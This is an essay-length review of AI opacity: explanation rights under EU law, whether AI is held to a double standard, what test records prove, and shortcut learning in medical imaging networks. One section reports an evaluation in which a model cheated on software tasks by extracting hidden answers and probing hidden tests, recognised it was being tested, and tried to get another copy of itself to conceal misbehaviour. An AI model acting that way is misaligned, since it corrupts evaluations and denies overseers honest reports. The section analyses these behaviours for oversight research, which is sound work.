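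A lender can give the last kind of explanation even if its network is opaque. The lender could tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had owed £5,000 less or lived at another address. It is harder for the lender to describe the principles *actually applied* when the network has found its own rule and nobody at the company knows what it is. The ruling does more against secrecy, because a company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An equivalent rule in the United States would have helped Rodríguez.

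The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant could learn that a network's score determined the outcome and that her debts counted against her, but the wording doesn't clearly entitle her to know how the network arrived at the score. The right covers only listed uses, which don't include software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. It would therefore not generally help the patient in von Eschenbach's example.

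The Act does more for the patient's doctor. Companies that sell high-risk systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the results, and must supply instructions that state how accurate the systems are and when they are known to fail. Hospitals and lenders will have to wait for this information, however, because an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

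Some AI companies have offered to let outsiders examine their work more closely than these laws require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators would understand a model's billions of weights no better than the company's own researchers do, but they could check whether the researchers had run the tests they claimed and whether anyone had left out embarrassing results. That would strengthen the part of the chain that depends on honesty. A patient or a loan applicant would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings and did not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

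## Whether AI is held to a stricter standard than people and medicines

Patients depend on doctors, technicians and auditors who are also opaque, yet people usually accept the ordinary reasons they give for their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demanding more than this from AI is a double standard. They suspect that the demand comes from overestimating how well people can explain their own decisions.

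They think people should have a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they deny that a good explanation has to describe the system's "innards". One of their examples is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee considered it unacceptable to use any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and it accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in fields such as law and medicine, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Judges and doctors don't have to pass such a test. If the opaque system would have made fewer mistakes, requiring a more transparent one gives people worse decisions.

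### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Zerilli and colleagues rely on a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain what something does by its physics, by how its parts work together, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain her decision well, and a description of billions of neurons would only obscure it. A judge explaining a sentencing decision also gives reasons of this kind, but at greater length.

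They want explanations of AI to resemble Mary's. A car insurer could tell a customer which facts about her driving counted for and against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. Engineers can produce such statements without examining the model's internal workings.

Von Eschenbach also wants principles and motives rather than an account of internal workings, so he doesn't apply the double standard they describe. But the insurer gives only a cause, while Mary gives a motive, though she may be wrong about what her motive was.

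### What people know about their own choices

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

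Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing what did. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional effect they reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same, so the readers apparently knew no more about the passage's effect on them than an outsider could guess.

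Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The shoppers' task was also unusual because there was no real difference in quality to guide them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about causes that are both obvious and plausible, and a judge who cites a defendant's ten earlier convictions is naming something that plausibly did affect the sentence.

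Other psychologists have disagreed about how much the work proves. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several related studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did have some access to what had influenced them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme was continuing its work. Wilson continued to defend the general idea, and *Self-Knowledge*, his review of later research with Dunn, describes much of the mind as inaccessible to consciousness.

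*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and that one pair seemed better, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This may defend introspection, but it is little help to a defendant who wants to know whether the newspaper stories about him influenced the judge, because that is a question about causes.

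The claim that people have no access to their own thinking therefore remains unproven, but there is better evidence for the weaker claim that people often misstate what influenced them. When psychologists asked people to describe their thinking after finishing a task, they found substantial forgetting or invention in every task they tried. Zerilli and colleagues need only the weaker claim. They also cite a review of research on courts which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them do their best to be impartial. Appeals don't always correct such influences, because higher courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest.

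Ordinary people seem to demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. That mistake may explain the double standard, but a stricter standard for AI could still be justified for other reasons.

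### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a parallel argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. London argues that patients can reasonably take such drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help, and that hospitals should judge opaque AI in the same way.

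London adds that explanations in medicine are often worse evidence than trials. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants who received them developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, although each presumably had a plausible theory behind it. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

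The comparison with medicines shows that doctors can be justified in using something they can't explain. But drug trials test what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas many tests of AI only compare its predictions with old records. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger.

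London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it. That is good advice, but following it requires someone to notice when the tested task differs from the intended one. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London proposes a trial that compares the system with ordinary care and measures patient outcomes. Passing such a trial, rather than only doing well on old records, would justify comparing a system with aspirin.

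A drug also stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, but a company may update its network after testing. Even an unchanged network will be used with scanners and patients unlike those in its test. London therefore wants hospitals to keep checking accuracy. A company that altered the molecule in a tablet would need new evidence that the tablet worked, and a company that retrains its network should arguably need just as much evidence.

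Unlike a tablet, which works whether or not the doctor understands it, a prediction helps a patient only if the doctor uses it well. Some of London's critics think a less accurate system could sometimes benefit patients more if their doctors understood it better. London's argument also doesn't extend easily to courts, where a defendant may object to the grounds for a decision even if the decision is accurate.

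### Reasons for asking more of AI

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) openly defends a double standard. Its example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 whose crash killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the software that kept the aircraft stable, and the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and decisions would be that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation doesn't help prevent another crash, because it leaves out the important fact that the design relied so heavily on one sensor that a single fault could cause a disaster.

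Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a neurological disorder may explain someone's behaviour better than beliefs and desires do. But scientists know too little about the brain to give such explanations routinely, whereas engineers can often examine an algorithm's design and change it. Because we choose how to build algorithms, we are also more responsible for what they do than for what other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh add in a note that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

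These are good reasons for examining machines more closely, but they needn't amount to a double standard. Both sides could accept a single rule that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. Software would have to be more transparent than people under this rule only because examining it is easier and invades nobody's privacy. The example is also weaker for neural networks than for ordinary software, because investigators could understand the reliance on one sensor but might find nothing they could use in the weights of a large network.

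In their other argument, Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine such a network, which recognises dogs using 1,200 numbers, each describing the colour of a pixel. One of its decisive features might be the seventh power of the first number, divided by the cube of the second, multiplied by the fourth and by the cube root of the fifth. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this formula. They conclude that such a network cannot be explained in terms of reasons, so people must rely on explanations of its design instead.

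If so, the network fails the ordinary standard that Zerilli and colleagues want to apply to everyone, so criticising it does not require a stricter one. Explaining the design would not help much, because the design includes the formula, which nobody can make sense of. People may not know how they recognise dogs either, but they can point to a tail and ears that someone else can see.

#### A familiar kind of opacity

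Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as neural networks but thinks their opacity is less dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes differ little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Some writers fear that an advanced AI might destroy humanity while carrying out a harmless-sounding instruction, which no human official would do. Hill also raises the more everyday worry that AI could find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. He sees no double standard, because he thinks we should be equally reluctant to let new kinds of humans make our decisions if they varied as much as AI systems do.

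Human opacity is more accurately called familiar than "safe", as Hill calls it, given the harm human officials have done. Courts know that a judge may favour her relatives, so they don't let her hear their cases. By contrast, the hospital network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images made a mistake that no radiologist would make and nobody would have thought to forbid. This is a strong reason to examine networks more closely, at least until people know their typical failings as well as they know judges'.

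#### One mistake repeated many times

A program can also decide far more cases than a person. Suppose 100 loan officers each decide 1,000 applications, and each wrongly refuses ten people because of a prejudice that none of the others share. Together they make 1,000 mistakes. A program that decides all 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them makes the same number, but the people wrongly refused may all be the same kind of applicant. Someone refused by a prejudiced officer can try another officer, but someone refused by the program will get the same answer at every branch. On the other hand, an auditor can spot 1,000 similar mistakes more easily than 100 separate prejudices, and the lender can correct them all at once.

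Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people have enormous influence too. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, so they think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. This concedes much of the practical point, because their standard implies that a program that decides for a whole country should face more scrutiny than one loan officer. A supreme court, too, has to publish reasons that lawyers can criticize.

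The case against holding AI to a stricter standard is less convincing on accountability. Unlike a program, a judge who behaves badly risks dismissal or disgrace. Defenders of opaque AI reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, whereas a program has no motives to restrain. But the company that sells the program may profit from leaving a fault alone, so outsiders need enough information about the program to hold the company to account.

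Human institutions such as juries and committees also make people justify themselves to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this always improves the reasons people give. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information. This is weak evidence about courts of appeal, though, because judges there have the time and the duty to ask whether each other's reasons are good.

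Von Eschenbach's second reply, in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, is that the standard should apply to the whole system of people and machines. The experts who vouch for a network can explain in ordinary terms why they rely on it. He thinks this makes the comparison between human and machine opacity less relevant. Judging the whole system does avoid unfairly comparing a network alone with a doctor who has the support of colleagues and a complaints procedure. But the experts may rely on the network only because it has a good record, a reason Zerilli and colleagues would already accept.

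### Findings that would justify a difference

Researchers could test whether people are more transparent than networks by examining both in the same way. They could give 200 judges the same case file, add a hostile newspaper story to half of the copies, compare the sentences, and ask the judges what had influenced them. They could then run a network on both versions of the file and check its explanations. If the judges' stated reasons matched the real influences much better than the network's explanations did, courts would be justified in accepting the judges' reasons while doubting the network's. If both matched equally badly, the charge of a double standard would be fair, but courts could respond by raising the standard for judges rather than lowering it for networks.

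Hill's argument depends on whether people can foresee a network's mistakes. Experienced radiologists could try to predict which scans a colleague would misread and which a network would. Closer scrutiny of the network would be justified if they were much worse at predicting its errors than the colleague's, particularly errors that harm patients. Records from several lenders could show whether applicants wrongly refused by one program are more likely to be wrongly refused elsewhere than applicants wrongly refused by a loan officer.

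Approved drugs and approved AI systems should be compared by how often they do worse in ordinary use than in their trials. If AI systems did so more often, regulators would have good reason to check them more frequently than drugs. To justify requiring transparency as well, regulators would need evidence that people who can inspect a system catch dangerous faults that trials and later checks miss. They would also have to weigh that benefit against any loss of accuracy. If, in every 1,000 patients, the more transparent system missed two extra tumours and inspecting it prevented only one serious error, the requirement would do more harm than good.

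## What a record of good performance can show about an opaque system

Suppose a hospital tests an opaque network on 300 scans that specialists have already diagnosed, and the network gets every one right. A computational reliabilist would count this as a reason to believe its next reading. It is a reason, but a weaker one than most people would guess, even if nothing unusual is happening inside the network.

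Let p be the network's true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row is (1 − p)^300. For an error rate of 1 per cent this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. So a network that misreads one scan in 100 would still get a perfect result about one time in 20. Statisticians would say that the test puts a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate. A simple approximation works for any test without errors:

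upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could therefore face as many as 1,000 mistakes from a network with a perfect record. Lowering the bound to one mistake in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without an error. The bound is also much looser for small groups. If six of the 300 patients had only one lung, the network's lack of errors on those six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39 per cent for such patients, because 0.61^6 is also about 0.05.

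The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and adding more cases of the same kind does not test this assumption. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated the amount of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation program, and because the network was opaque, it was hard to find out why.

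Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning makes the assumption especially risky. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard for engineers to tell which ones to discard. In some fields, unusual cases are also much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test may miss many kinds of them. He concludes that accuracy on test data can never by itself justify believing that a network is reliable. That seems too strong for a network that sorts identical parts in a factory where nothing changes, but more plausible for one used in a hospital, where scanners, patients and treatments change regularly.

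### Good results for bad reasons

The standard warning is the pneumonia network that seemed to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project behind it, which dates from the mid-1990s and aimed to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one set of records, the neural networks gave a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors.

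The team inferred the networks' mistake about asthma, but nobody saw the networks make it. The team had read a less accurate, rule-based model, which included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and concluded that networks trained on the same kind of records must have learned the same thing.

Testing the networks on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. Because intensive care had saved many of the asthma patients in those records, a network that rated them high-risk would have scored worse. A tester who suspected a problem could have found it by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. The team already knew about the asthma problem and several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network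 might then have recommended sending them home.

A later model supports their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It beat logistic regression by about 1.4 percentage points on the same measure, where the old networks had beaten it by about 2. Its curves showed the familiar pattern of asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, and showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. If they were right, reading the model exposed two other dangerous patterns in records that researchers had been using for 20 years.

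#### X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020 several groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what image features they relied on. Their first collection combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken from scientific articles and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Earlier groups had assembled their data in much the same way, which was a serious weakness because a network could classify every image correctly just by identifying its source.

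The networks did very well on images held back from the same collection. On X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images. They expected fewer problems because those images all came from one region, but these networks also did badly on the first collection. Simpler models did no better.

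Outside testing had shown that something was wrong but not what, so the researchers drew heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows added to it, or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

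Testing at another hospital can also miss such faults. Infected patients tended to be positioned differently from the others in both collections, so a network could rely on their position and still do well in Spain. Networks could also tell men from women at new hospitals, so if more men than women were infected everywhere, a network that partly guessed from a patient's sex would pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside testing is not enough and that hospitals should require explanations before using such systems.

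Their study supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The heat maps suggested where to look, but the proof came from the experiment with the letters, which anyone who could run the network on altered images could have done. The maps were valuable because, without them, few people would have thought to test the letters.

Researchers can also look for such faults in the data before using it to train a system. Geirhos (2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained separate programs to detect particular shortcuts in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. They found that infected and uninfected patients' images differed in sharpness and contrast in one widely used collection, but not in three compiled by medical professionals.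 This method requires few resources and doesn't depend on understanding any network, but it finds only the kinds of shortcut that researchers think to look for.

These X-ray networks are several years old, and no hospital would choose one today. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts also affect networks for other diseases and networks of other designs, and that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help.

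### Tests that a model can cheat or recognise

A network that reads X-rays can only produce a score, but current language models can write and run programs during a test. This gives them new ways to do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time, not how long it can keep running. The tasks were in software, and the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it submitted unfinished work containing code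 designed to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

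METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors in ability.

The same thing had happened with the X-rays, where networks got the right answers by reading the letters in the corner. In both cases, it was impossible to tell a real success from a false one by the score alone. METR could tell them apart because it examined what the model had done during a task, not just whether its answer passed. That is a kind of inspection, but it does not require understanding the model's weights.

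#### When being tested makes a difference

Models can sometimes also recognise that they are being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in future use, even if the test is otherwise realistic.

The arithmetic of the 300 scans also applies to a model that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it fails to recognise one test in 100, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 tests without being caught. If it fails to recognise one in 1,000, its chance is about 74 per cent, and if it recognises every test, no number of tests will catch it. Testing can therefore expose a model that is bad at recognising tests, but it becomes less useful as models get better at it.

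The incidents of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported such incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether such models behave better or only hide their misbehaviour, and that settling this would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

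The reasoning is sound but limited. If bad behaviour shows that monitoring works, and good behaviour may show that it has failed, no record of behaviour can settle whether a model is safe. A company would need an independent way to find out whether its monitoring works. For example, it could train a model to misbehave in secret and see whether its staff catch it.

Outsiders also have to consider who controls the record. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

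### Whether a network is like a thermometer or an expert

People rely on thermometers and experts without checking every result. Duede considers whether they can rely on networks for the same reasons, and rejects both comparisons.

Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know why their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before anyone had heard of pH. Duede thinks they were justified in relying on these instruments because a stable physical process connected each one to the world. Once people had found the conditions in which an instrument worked, they could count on it to keep working in them. A network's output, by contrast, depends on a mathematical function learned from data, and no law of nature guarantees that this function will respond to disease rather than to letters in the corner of an image.

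Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a procedure. The scientists who use them may be unable to check every step, but they know which equations the program solves, why the method works and when it stops working. The owners of a network know how it does its arithmetic, but not what principles, if any, that arithmetic follows.

The contrast between neural networks and physical instruments is less sharp than Duede suggests, and is a matter of degree. Early thermometers were open to the air and responded to air pressure as well as temperature, much as the X-ray networks responded to letters in the images as well as to the lungs. Makers solved the problem by sealing the tube. But a thermometer responds to only a few things, and a physicist can vary them one at a time. An image has thousands of pixels that can vary in countless combinations, so nobody could test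 a network on everything it might respond to. This makes it much harder to find the conditions in which a network works.

The comparison with experts also fails because nobody can examine a network's reasons for its outputs, even if it has reasons in some sense. Duede imagines a physicist who accepts a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. The physicist doesn't have to understand the proof herself, but somebody must have checked it, since the mathematician's reputation cannot make the theorem true. The reviewers can read the mathematician's reasons in the proof, but people have to guess a network's reasons from a heat map or a simple formula, which shows roughly how the output would change if the input changed.

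Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but in a new way that philosophers have yet to describe, and he expects experiments on the networks themselves to be part of that justification. His main evidence is how much deep learning has already achieved in science. But a list of achievements is a track record, and he has just argued that track records are not enough. He could instead point out that scientists accepted many of these achievements because they could confirm the results without the network. He agrees that opacity does not matter when they can do this.

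### Results that people can check without the network

Mathematics provides the clearest cases. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an unreleased version of the company's model Astra had solved ten research problems. People used the same model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

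When an opaque model writes a proof that its answer is right, Lean can check the proof without relying on the model. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem they wanted, because a model could prove a slightly different and much easier one. They can do that by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

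These results also show the difference between checking an output and judging a record. The ten proofs are equally good however many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, but its record depends on that number. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. Mathematicians could expect the model to solve most similar problems if it solved ten out of 12, but should expect it to fail 99 times in 100 if it solved ten out of 1,000.

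Checking takes much longer when there is no formal proof. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set to see whether AI could produce proofs that people can check. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish without expert review whether such proofs were correct.

An expert can check an informal proof too, because the whole argument is on the page. But if a company published 700 manuscripts at once, without formal proofs, a mathematician who spent a week on each would need more than 13 years to check them all. Until somebody has read a manuscript, the only reason to believe it is the model's record, and success on problems with formal proofs may not predict success on problems without them.

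#### Asteroids and black holes

Astronomers cannot prove their results in this way, but they can often check them by other means. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose images show them as faint trails. A group of 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails. Researchers used these to train a network, which then searched the full archive and marked another 2,487 possible trails. The scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 per cent.

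A medical test that was wrong about a third of the people it flagged could do a lot of harm. Here, the same error rate took up some of the scientists' time, because they looked at every flagged trail themselves. They did not need to know how the network recognised trails, since people can recognise them too. But this check catches only false alarms. To estimate how many trails the network missed, someone would have to search a sample of the images it left unmarked.

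A system's output is harder to check when nobody knows what the right answer looks like. The Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world, produces images of black holes from measurements with large gaps, and many different images fit the same data. So the astronomers reconstructed each image by several methods and trusted only the features that appeared consistently across methods. Most reconstructions showed a bright ring. The positions of the brightest spots on the ring varied with the method, so the astronomers treated those spots as artefacts.

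Doboszewski and Elder think an opaque network could join these methods if it met similar standards. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities. Researchers should track any bias their choices introduce and test the network first on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. For discoveries beyond that range, its results should agree with those of independent methods. If a network meets these conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make it explainable.

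Their own example shows how hard it can be to establish independence. A method called PRIMO has produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original, by filling gaps in the data with patterns learned from 30,720 simulated images. PRIMO is not a deep network, but it depends on simulations that are partly opaque. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no single simulation has matched all 11 facts astronomers tested it against, and they can't tell which assumption is to blame. Two methods that both learned from these simulations might agree on a detail only because the simulations were wrong about it. PRIMO has passed some tests for this problem with M87. In one, researchers trained it on random structures instead of simulated black holes, and it still recovered the right images.

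### When opacity matters less

How much opacity matters depends largely on how hard it is to check a single result. If people check each result before acting on it, they can use a system that is often wrong and that nobody understands. A computer can verify a formal proof much more easily than anyone could find it, and scientists can look at 2,487 marked trails much faster than they could search the archive. In medicine, a biopsy can often confirm that a tumour is malignant, but it is unpleasant and carries some risk for the patient.

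If users cannot check each result, they have to rely on the system's record, and opacity matters more. A good record is still strong evidence when the test was large, conditions have stayed the same, and people soon discover mistakes and can correct them. A bank's fraud detector may meet all these conditions, since customers will quickly complain if it blocks a genuine payment. Doboszewski and Elder add that mistakes in astronomy are unlikely to cause anyone serious harm, whereas people who are sentenced or refused parole may have a right to know why.

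The hardest cases are those where acting on a prediction hides whether it was correct, as when a court detains a defendant because of his COMPAS score. If a network predicts that a tumour will spread and the patient has chemotherapy and recovers, her doctors can't tell whether the treatment saved her or the network was wrong. A network later trained on hospital records that include recoveries like hers could learn that such tumours are harmless, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma protects people.

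## Whether explanations help people trust AI when they should

When a doctor can't check a network's prediction, an explanation might still help her decide whether to believe it. A heat map that highlights a shadow on the lung would support the prediction, and one that highlights the edge of the image would count against it. Much of the demand for explainable AI is based on the assumption that people use explanations this way. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice, with or without explanations, and recording how they use the advice.

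### Two ways of measuring trust

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers use the word "trust" for two different measurements. Some ask people what they think of a system, usually with a questionnaire. One such questionnaire has 12 items, and the average of the answers serves as a person's level of trust. Other researchers observe whether people follow the system's advice. When the advice is a number, they can calculate how far people move towards it:

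weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone values an apartment at $600,000, sees a model's estimate of $800,000, and settles on $700,000. She has moved $100,000 across a $200,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the model's estimate and 1 if she adopted it.

Scharowski and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and argue that neither dependably predicts the other. A nurse with too many patients may follow a program she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else. A confident surgeon may trust the same program and still follow his own judgement. In one experiment they cite, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

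Confusing trust as an attitude with trust as behavior can make compatible results look contradictory. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of cases in which people followed a program's advice about fake hotel reviews, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that showing people its inner workings helped them understand it but did not change their trust. Explanations could easily make people follow a program more often without changing how much they say they trust it. Neither study measured trust in Baier's sense, since a person can feel confident in a program and follow it without thinking it has any good will toward her.

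Both measurements also leave out whether the advice was any good. Suppose a network judges whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, and it is right about 80 of them. A doctor sees its answers and makes the final decisions:

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 scans) | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20 scans) | 15 (overreliance) | 5 (appropriate rejection) |

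There are only two possible answers, so the doctor is right whenever she rejects wrong advice. She makes 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions, three fewer than the network would have made alone.

Now suppose the network adds explanations that sound convincing whether or not it is right. The doctor follows 77 of the 80 right answers and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. She follows the advice 96 times instead of 87, so by Lai and Tan's measure the explanations have increased her trust. But she makes only 78 correct decisions, and she catches one of the network's mistakes instead of five. With better explanations, she might follow 76 of the right answers and only eight of the wrong ones. She would then make 88 correct decisions, even though she would follow the advice less often than without explanations.

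### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of transparency itself, using a model simple enough for anyone to read. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some people saw how the model worked. In its simplest form, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting figure. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, and could not be due to an unfaithful explanation.

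People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. Relying more on the model would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds the full value of every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so its price for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information to spot the problem, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

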